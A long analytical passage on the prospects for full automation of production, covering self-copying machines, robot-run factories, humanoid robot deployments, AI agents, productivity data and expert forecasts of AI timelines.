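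According to the website, the printer can make 70% of itself. Such percentages depend heavily on what people count. Counting parts gives a plastic bracket the same weight as a microchip, which is far harder to make. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), a Bath thesis, lists parts that the printer is unlikely to make until the far future, including motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics. NASA's lunar factory would have had to import similar "vitamin parts". People also supply the RepRap with plastic and electricity.

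Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that about 4,500 machines existed after two and a half years. If they all descended from one printer, their number doubled about every two and a half months. That looks like the exponential growth that Drexler and the Extropians expected, but people assembled the machines and bought the parts that the printers did not make.

RepRap's growth through self-copying did not continue. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners printed another printer, and mass-produced models based on RepRap's free design had become cheaper than making one at home. A machine that copies itself is economically useful only if its copies cost less than machines from a specialised factory. RepRap might have done better if it had not needed a person's time for every copy.

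### Robots that build with finished modules

In 2005 Hod Lipson's group, then at Cornell University, demonstrated a robot that assembled a copy of itself. The robot was a tower of four motorised cubes that could swivel and grip one another with magnets. It picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. People had to keep placing new cubes within its reach, and each cube already contained a motor and electronics.

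Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group built robots that grow. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a module called a Truss Link, a 28-centimetre bar that can stretch to 43 centimetres. It has a magnet at each end, and its materials cost more than $200. One bar can only crawl backwards and forwards, but several can join into a robot that moves in other ways.

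In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat shape and then folded into a pyramid. The pyramid picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another test, a robot dropped a bar that was simulating a dead battery and replaced it with another bar it found nearby.

A person controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout, sometimes by starting short programmed movements. The researchers also built a course with slopes, a ledge and an obstacle to help the robot fold. They made 37 attempts at the pyramid while they adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, they succeeded on the sixth attempt. When one robot helped lift another into shape, three of the last ten attempts worked.

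Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape formed in 44% of the runs, but the pyramid never did. They conclude that, with enough time, bars moving at random could "grow". That may be true, but the simulation does not show how long it would take, and a useful robot would need a controller that does not depend on luck.

### From modules to raw material

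Copying from finished modules is far easier than copying from raw material because the hardest work, making the modules, is already done. To copy a tower of four cubes, a robot has to put four identical objects in the right places, and magnets pull the parts into line, which often corrects small errors. To make one cube from raw material, machines would have to do everything from mining the ores to printing the circuits, and also make the equipment for each step.

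Wyder and colleagues compare their modules, called Truss Links, to the 20 or so amino acids from which living things build proteins. The comparison makes the robots look closer to life than they are. An amino acid contains a few dozen atoms at most, and the bacterium *E. coli* can make all 20 from sugar and simple salts. Truss Link robots cannot make the motors, batteries or circuit board that each module contains. Their closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply, is therefore limited to assembling their whole structure from ready-made parts.

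RepRap, by contrast, makes many parts but assembles none of them. A machine that did both would be a real advance, but it still wouldn't make the motors or chips, or refine the materials. CBN's tools work much closer to the level of raw material, but they can't make another tool molecule, let alone the microscope. No machine or group of machines has made a complete working copy of itself from raw material without people. Altman's robots, NASA's factory and Drexler's assemblers all depend on the claim that machines can do this, and that claim hasn't been tested as a whole.

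Engineers could test self-copying in stages on Earth. They might give an automated workshop metal bars, plastic, wire and finished chips, and see whether it could build a second workshop while people stayed outside. The second would then have to build a third, because a worn tool or slightly inaccurate part might leave the first copy working but ruin later ones. If that succeeded, the engineers could stop supplying the wire, then the metal, and finally the chips, and measure how much larger and slower the workshop became each time.

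## Factories, robots and AI agents at work

Some factories already use robots to make robots, though people still work in them. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described a plant in Japan owned by FANUC, a maker of robots and machine tools. Nineteen people worked on its machining floor by day and none at night. The plant made 250 machines a month, 100 of them robots.

By 2021 FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month and had capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Its output was 80 times that of the plant Drexler described, but it came from several factories, where FANUC still employs people.

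### Robots making robots

FANUC's machining plants can run unattended for long hours, including nights and weekends, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. The largest of them opened in September 2018 at the foot of Mount Tsukuba and makes parts for robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how a part passes through it:

1. A robot with a magnet or a suction gripper picks a piece of raw metal out of a jumbled pile.
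2. The piece goes to one of 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera finds the piece, and a robot loads it into a machine tool.
3. A large robot holds the finished part while a small one removes the burrs, the rough edges that cutting leaves behind.
4. A measuring machine checks the part's dimensions.
5. A conveyor carries the part to the robot factory next door.

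Driverless carts carry pieces between the stages. If a camera fails to find a piece, the system tries again without stopping the cell, because a cell that stops at midnight could sit idle until morning.

FANUC describes the plant as automated "from input to output", but lists visual inspection and screw inspection as still difficult to automate. Elsewhere, workers assemble spindles beside collaborative robots, which can safely share a workspace with people. Workers and robots also assemble the heavy parts of moulding machines together. When FANUC moved machining from two older factories into a new one in June 2024, it also automated some of the preparation, such as changing the jaws that grip parts in a lathe. It designed the new building with workers in mind, so it evidently expects people to work there.

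Machining was probably the easiest place to start, because metal parts are rigid and a machine tool repeats the same cuts. FANUC's robots help make many robot components, including motors, controllers, cabinets and plastic parts. This is impressive for one company but still far from complete closure, because FANUC's list of factories includes no steelworks or chip plant.

### A phone factory in the dark

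A "dark factory" is one that could run with the lights off because nobody needs to see. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened one in Beijing in 2024. It cost 2.4 billion yuan, about $343 million, and has 11 production lines, according to Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. Sensors track conditions such as soldering temperature and conveyor vibration, and software adjusts the machines. For example, it changes the pump pressure if the weather makes the glue thicker.

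Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said that its phone plant had automated 100% of its "key processes". The whole production line is 81% automated, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. People still load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, take finished phones to the packaging equipment, supervise and do maintenance. If 81% meant 81 of 100 equally long tasks, people would still do about a fifth of the original work on each phone.

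Xiaomi's speed figures also seem inconsistent. The company puts assembly at about six seconds a phone and the plant's capacity at more than 10 million phones a year. At one phone every six seconds, the plant would make only about 5 million a year. Ten million requires one every three seconds, the rate New Atlas gave when the plant opened. All these numbers come from Xiaomi, and capacity is how much the plant could make, which may be more than it sells.

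The plant also starts with finished components, so it shows only that machines can do most of the last stage of making a phone, for a company that makes huge numbers of very similar phones. It does not show whether machines could also mine the metals or make the chips.

### Tesla's retreat

Tesla tried to go further with a product that is much harder to assemble. It hoped to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week in 2018 but was building fewer than half that many when IMD's *Tesla’s problem* appeared. It also missed a weekly target of 2,500 in the first quarter, according to SupplyChainBrain. In April Musk told CBS that the robots had slowed production. He said Tesla had built a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, and had removed all of it.

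*Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk said too much automation had contributed to months of "production hell". Tesla replaced some of the machinery with people. After the change, Musk expected Tesla to make about 2,000 cars a week, and more later in the spring (The Next Web, 2018).

A line of linked machines can stop often even when each machine is reliable. If a line has 100 stations that each work 99.5% of the time, and every station has to wait whenever another stops, the whole line runs only about 61% of the time. Carmakers can keep extra parts between stations so that one fault does not stop everything, but that takes space and money.

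IMD blames a neglect of adaptability, since people cope with change much better than machines do. This explanation is plausible for a new car, because engineers keep changing its parts during the first months of production. A supervisor can show a worker a new way to fit a part in a few minutes, while a robot in 2018 had to be reprogrammed.

Tesla was not the first carmaker to learn this. CleanTechnica's *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (2018) cites Jeffrey Liker, who has written about Toyota's methods. Liker says that Toyota automated too heavily and too fast in the late 1970s, with bad results, and that other carmakers have made much the same mistake. The problem was therefore probably not specific to Tesla's management.

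The episode is weaker evidence about robots that use modern AI, because an AI that could see a changed part and work out how to fit it would remove much of the difficulty. It is better evidence about forecasts, because Musk knew the factory as well as anyone and still badly overestimated what its robots could do within a year. That is a reason to be cautious about his prediction that work will be optional.

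### Cloth, cables and awkward screws

Factory robots do best when every part is rigid and arrives in the same place. Six numbers describe where a steel bracket is and which way it faces, and a robot that has those numbers can repeat one movement thousands of times. Cloth is harder for a robot to handle because it can fold or stretch in too many ways to describe with a short list of numbers, and it changes shape as soon as a gripper touches it.

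Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, as Binder points out in AI Frontiers. But they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. A company can easily recover that expense if it makes a million identical brackets, but probably not if it makes 200 shirts in one style and then changes the style.

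Cloth is hard for robots to handle. A robot that grips it too hard distorts it, and one that grips too gently can't pick it up, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, showed a prototype humanoid at an exhibition in Hangzhou in May 2026. The robot took one piece of cloth from a pile, lined it up and placed it in an automatic sewing machine. A reporter for the Chinese news outlet 潮新闻 saw it take ten seconds to get the cloth onto the table. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), Aitu's chief executive puts the robot's efficiency at 20–30% of a worker's. The robot also needs different hands for different jobs.

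Even so, a robot that worked at a quarter of a person's pace and never stopped would do 42 hours of human work in a week, slightly more than one full-time worker. Whether it was worth buying would depend on its price, how often it failed and who had to fix the failures.

Rigid parts can also be difficult for robots. Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, gives the example of screws in the same article. Threads can run in either direction, the screw has to line up before it turns, and some nuts are slightly the wrong size. An experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand. Older workers in chemical plants can tell from a machine's noise or vibration that something is wrong, but few have written down how they do it.

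A bicycle has plenty of parts like these, including brake cables, inner tubes, handlebar tape and dozens of small screws, so it is not surprising that the Portuguese assembly line Monocle described still has many manual steps.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the product or the process. Binder argues that production needs so much dexterity now because people designed it around human hands, and that a tool bolted to a robot's arm needs no fingers to hold it. AI is also making the original tasks easier for robots, which can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The remaining difficulty with flexible materials is mostly handling them quickly and reliably enough to justify the cost.

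### How many humanoids there are

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, having installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Most do not look like people. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. Even Singapore, which ranks second with 873, has more than 11 employees for each robot. The total number of robots grew by 9% in 2025, a rate at which it would double in about eight years. Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling to take one year once robot factories run themselves.

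The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a far smaller base. Three counts for the first half of 2026 give similar shipment totals but differ on what the robots were for. One count is from the market researcher IDC, reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), and the others are from Counterpoint Research (2026) and TechNode (2026).

| Source | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | What they were for |
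|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Sellers | Close to 25,000 | About 30% real-world work; about 70% laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data collection |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | 13% manufacturing; 5% warehousing and logistics; about 19% service and guidance; over 60% entertainment, data and research |
| TechNode | About 19,100 | More than 70% "industrial and commercial" |

The disagreement is probably about how uses are categorised. A robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre is in commercial use but doesn't make anything. Counterpoint's breakdown is the most useful because it separates factories and warehouses from everything else. By its figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, while factories were installing ordinary industrial robots at a rate of about 300,000 every six months.

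Altman's first million humanoids would take about twenty years at IDC's rate for early 2026, down from about sixty at the output Epoch AI used.

Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in the last quarter of 2026. Musk told investors that it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, which is four times the weekly number of cars Tesla was aiming for in 2018. He said sales to other companies would probably start around the end of 2027.

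### What humanoids do for paying customers

Agility Robotics, an American company, has some of the best evidence of paid work. Its two-legged robot, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia that the logistics company GXO runs. Digit also moved about 25,000 boxes at sites of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy, as Sellers reports from Agility's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Agility supplied the figure, but it deserves more trust than a promotional video because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal action.

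If 98% means Digit mishandled one tote in 50, it made about 500 mistakes at Schaeffler. That could be acceptable in a warehouse if one person looked after many robots. A factory with no people would need other machines to detect each dropped tote, pick it up and deal with anything that spilled.

Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit, has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. That is about as many hours as 32 full-time employees work in a year. In 2025, Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. It also has orders worth more than $300 million from one customer for the next version of Digit, which suggests that at least one company expects to use many of these robots.

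The next version will rent for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 to set it up. Over five years this comes to $535,000, or $107,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of $40,000 a year for an American manual worker is about $20 an hour. Suppose the robot works at half a person's pace:

- If it runs every hour of the year, it does 4,380 hours of human work at about $24 an hour.
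- If it runs for one ordinary shift, it does 1,000 hours of human work at about $107 an hour.

In the first case the robot costs roughly the same as a worker, including benefits, but in the second it cannot compete with one. No robot runs every hour of the year, but a fairly small improvement in speed or price could make one worth renting for a warehouse that never closes.

Half a person's pace is a realistic assumption for some current humanoid robots. According to Jacobs' *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, the Chinese company UBTech admits that its Walker S2 is only 30–50% as productive as a human worker. UBTech sells the robot, so it has little reason to understate the figure. VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* reports that people also have to change the robot's hands between tasks.

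UBTech is aiming for 80% of human performance by 2027. It delivered 500 factory humanoids in 2025 and in January 2026 hoped to produce 10,000 by the end of the year, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). By August, after delivering about a thousand humanoids in six months, it had raised its shipment forecast for the Walker S series to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research. That is half the number it had hoped to produce, although production and shipments are not quite the same.

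BMW used robots from the American company Figure AI for 11 months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded over 90,000 pieces of sheet metal, an average of about 270 a day, and helped make more than 30,000 cars. In a later job there, Figure's robot moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW manager said that such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). BMW's opinion is useful because it is a customer and does not sell humanoids.

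### Demonstrations

Demonstrations usually look better. In June 2026 eight robots from the Chinese company Agibot worked around the clock for six days on a tablet production line in Nanchang, loading, unloading and moving products. They placed items to within a millimetre and told good products from bad ones every time, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that the run lasted 140 hours, with a 99.9% success rate.

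This was a real production line, so it was a better test than a trade show. But the Shanghai government calls it "prototype validation", and six days is too short to find out how often a robot's joints wear out. At a 99.9% success rate, a robot that loaded a tablet every 20 seconds would fail about four times in 24 hours.

Some companies sign agreements for robots long before the robots do any work. Airbus agreed to take UBTech's Walker S2 robot, but said the collaboration was in a "very early concept testing phase". UBTech's big partnerships have so far been limited to pilots and tests, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

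The 潮新闻 reporter asked several Chinese manufacturers to allow a visit to see humanoid robots at work, and all of them refused. They usually explained that the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. At a plant owned by the carmaker Zeekr, the robots had indeed gone back for more testing. This is normal for a new machine, but it suggests that the factory could run without them.

The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will use humanoid robots in full production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. It expects single-purpose wheeled robots to do better in busy warehouses for now. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the *New York Times* that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can often do the same repetitive job. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. Euronews'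 *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids that make headlines.

Slow sales of humanoid robots would be weak evidence about automation in general, because the machines that do the work could have wheels, six arms or no head.

### AI agents and office work

AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are advancing faster than robots. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

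Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers give them. It would rise if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents are bad at, and fall if they grew more confident and assigned harder ones, so it may not measure the agents' improvement exactly.

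A job also involves more than a series of separate three-hour tasks. If a project consists of five such tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, and one failure ruins it, the agent completes the project about 2% of the time. In practice, people check and repair the work, so agents can be very useful long before they can replace anyone. OpenAI staff still decide what to do and give the agents limited pieces of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, and high-level planning is only a small part of what the agents do.

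It is also unclear whether the agents are cheaper than people. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company would. The spending makes sense if it lets an expensive researcher do much more.

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gave AI agents 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. People judged whether a client would accept each result. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved so much since then that this score is useful as a baseline but not as a guide to what they can do now.

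In most of today's scenarios, AI automates office work first, which fits the contrast between agents and robots. A company can also give a better agent to every customer on the day it is ready, whereas a better robot has to be manufactured, installed and repaired.

### Productivity and pay

None of this has transformed the American economy yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

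Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that the share is below half.

The share in the second figure falls whenever profits and other incomes grow faster than pay, so the figure is not proof that machines are replacing workers. A shortage of computer chips could lower the share by raising chip makers' profits, even if nobody lost a job. The figure also can't be compared directly with the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in which labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. Their starting point is so much higher that they must be using a broader measure.

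The modest productivity figure does not rule out rapid change later. In the workshop with 100 tasks, automating the first 50 only doubled the speed, and most of the gain came from the last few. Rising wages would not rule it out either, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model may rise for years before they collapse.

Binder gives another reason why national figures would react late, which is that fully automated industry would start out tiny. Suppose it makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year:

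| Year | Points added to economic growth | Size at the end of the year, as a share of today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 6.4 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 51.2 | 102.4% |

For the first three years, economists could easily mistake this growth for ordinary variation. The figures would also look much the same if automated industry grew quickly for three years and then ran out of parts, customers or jobs that robots could do. A better early indicator would be the number of people that robot and machine-tool factories need for each machine they produce.

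## Expert surveys, forecasts and the record of past predictions

Economic statistics can't yet show whether or when machines will take over production. Surveys and forecasts show what informed people expect, but most of them are about AI rather than mines and factories.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 it emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of the roughly 18,500 people whose email addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

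*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports two sets of estimates. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

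AI Impacts had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The 2016 response rate comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

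### Why the answers were 69 years apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post, points out that AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences in the respondents' backgrounds are unlikely to explain the gap between the forecasts.

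Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a robot surgeon may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" in general. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they thought about occupations. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

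Some respondents may have estimated when machines would actually replace people, despite the instructions. Specialists can make this mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says, for example, that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

The method of combining answers probably matters as well. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rose over time, and then averaged the curves. Suppose 45 out of 100 people are sure that full automation will never happen. The average can reach 50% only at a date by which the other 55 are, on average, about 91% sure it will have happened. If five of the sceptics join the others, those 60 need to be only 83% sure, a level they might reach decades earlier. A small change in the number of sceptics can move the date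 a long way, so 2116 may not be close to what a typical researcher had in mind.

Even the forecast date for all tasks depended heavily on how the question was asked. People asked for the year in which the chance of success would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the equivalent figure was 34 years for people asked for the chance of success within 10, 20 or 40 years.

AI Impacts also estimated the date a third way. It asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give a median of 19 years in the 2025 journal version of the paper. This is close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. It supports the earlier date for AI, but gives weaker support for mining or plumbing, which few of these researchers study.

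### Newer surveys of experts and economists

In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one. The survey's respondents answered before today's AI agents existed, so it now mainly shows what researchers thought at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a smaller group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

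In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms even very good professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

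The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, so an expert with these views would reach even odds overall only in the late 2050s. The definition also excludes everything that requires a robot. An AI that cost five times as much as a bookkeeper could qualify as AGI without putting any bookkeepers out of work.

Economists expect people to keep working even if AI improves quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The figure was 62.6% in 2025, and the low end of the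 economists' range for 2050 is 45.5%.

These figures cover all work, so they don't show how many factory workers the economists expect there to be. But when the economists ranked occupations by expected change in employment up to 2030, they put assemblers and machine operators near the bottom.

### A forecast of automated AI research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress than most of the LEAP panel. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much:

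- A *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI*, which could automate all white-collar work, has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues took their main evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

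METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 is one way to get from a twofold speed-up to 1.7. Applying the same exponent to METR's full range gives about 1.2 to 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending AI staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027 once they adjust it to fit the 1.7 figure. The methods roughly agree, but several depend on data from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

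Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks that some people are overreacting to METR's report, but that anyone who rules out superintelligence in 2027 is making a clear mistake. He also distinguishes the date an AI gains an ability from the date it affects the physical world.

AI researchers choose experiments, write code and study results, all at a computer. Neither of the group's milestones requires a machine that can do the physical work of production, such as driving an excavator, rewiring a furnace or replacing a worn bearing. Even if a superhuman AI researcher designed an excellent robot in 2027, somebody would still have to build it in very large numbers.

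In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of forecasts about manual jobs, a professional forecaster notes that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". If humanoid shipments started at IDC's rate for early 2026, about 50,000 a year, and doubled every year, total shipments would pass 7 million in the eighth year, enough to eliminate those jobs if each robot replaced one worker. Other kinds of machine could do some of the work sooner, but 7 million jobs are a small part of the world's manual labour.

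In *AI 2027*, superintelligence shortens this wait considerably. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected slower change. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after it could do every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years.

### Predictions that have come due

People have been predicting the automation of all work since AI research began. Some of their dates have now passed or are close.

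| Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer: machines will be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years | Wrong in 1985, and still wrong |
| 1981 | A NASA scientist, cited in *Engines of Creation*: self-replicating robots within twenty years | Wrong in 2001. No robot can yet copy itself from raw material |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*: a $10 million supercomputer will match the computing power of a human brain before 2010 | Right, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's power. Virginia Tech built such a computer in 2003 for about $5 million |
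| 1990s | The Extropian FAQ: nanotechnology will produce desktop factories that copy themselves within hours | None exists after about thirty years |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Late. By 2026 AI had outdone experts in parts of mathematics, but not at everything |
| 1999 | Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: almost no human employment in production, farming and transport by 2029 | Not yet due, but very unlikely |
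| 2024 | Elon Musk: Tesla will, "hopefully", be making humanoids in large numbers for other companies in 2026 | Late. Musk now expects sales to other companies to start around the end of 2027 |

Only Moravec's prediction, which was about computing power, came true on time. The Virginia Tech machine could perform about 10 trillion operations a second, Moravec's estimate for a brain, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Computers now do much of the work of running factories, but factories also need motors, gearboxes and people to maintain them, and these have not become cheaper nearly as fast as computing.

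Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, which looked rash for many years and now looks reasonable. He gave the same date for the automation of factories and farms, but that forecast looks hopeless, since people still far outnumber robots in factories.

Vinge was more careful than the table suggests. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that wider range could still prove correct.

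The table can't show how often such predictions fail in general, because people remember and quote the bold ones. If another NASA scientist said in 1981 that self-replicating robots were at least fifty years away, Drexler had little reason to mention it.

### Too early and too late

Sceptics can point out that the predicted dates for physical automation keep slipping. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that making a machine work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than making it work for the first few dozen customers. He thinks enthusiasts assume that supply chains and customer support will just happen.

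Driverless cars support his argument. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) put the company's total at more than half a million rides a week. Brin's prediction was only about three years too early for the first public service, but people still do nearly all the world's driving.

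Grace and colleagues find that researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, but those of AI researchers to be automated earlier.

Many recent forecasts about AI, however, have been too pessimistic. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, followed in November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic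 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

The same researchers expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, and expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of that kind ten years later. AI solved such a problem first. Most tasks that require robots to handle or assemble objects "remain largely in the lab", according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026). The wiring forecast runs to 2040, so it could still prove right.

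Shorter forecasts have missed in both directions:

- *AI 2027* was too early at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.
- In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.
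- LEAP's forecasters were too cautious. AI did better on benchmarks than most of them had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.
- In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had even closed.

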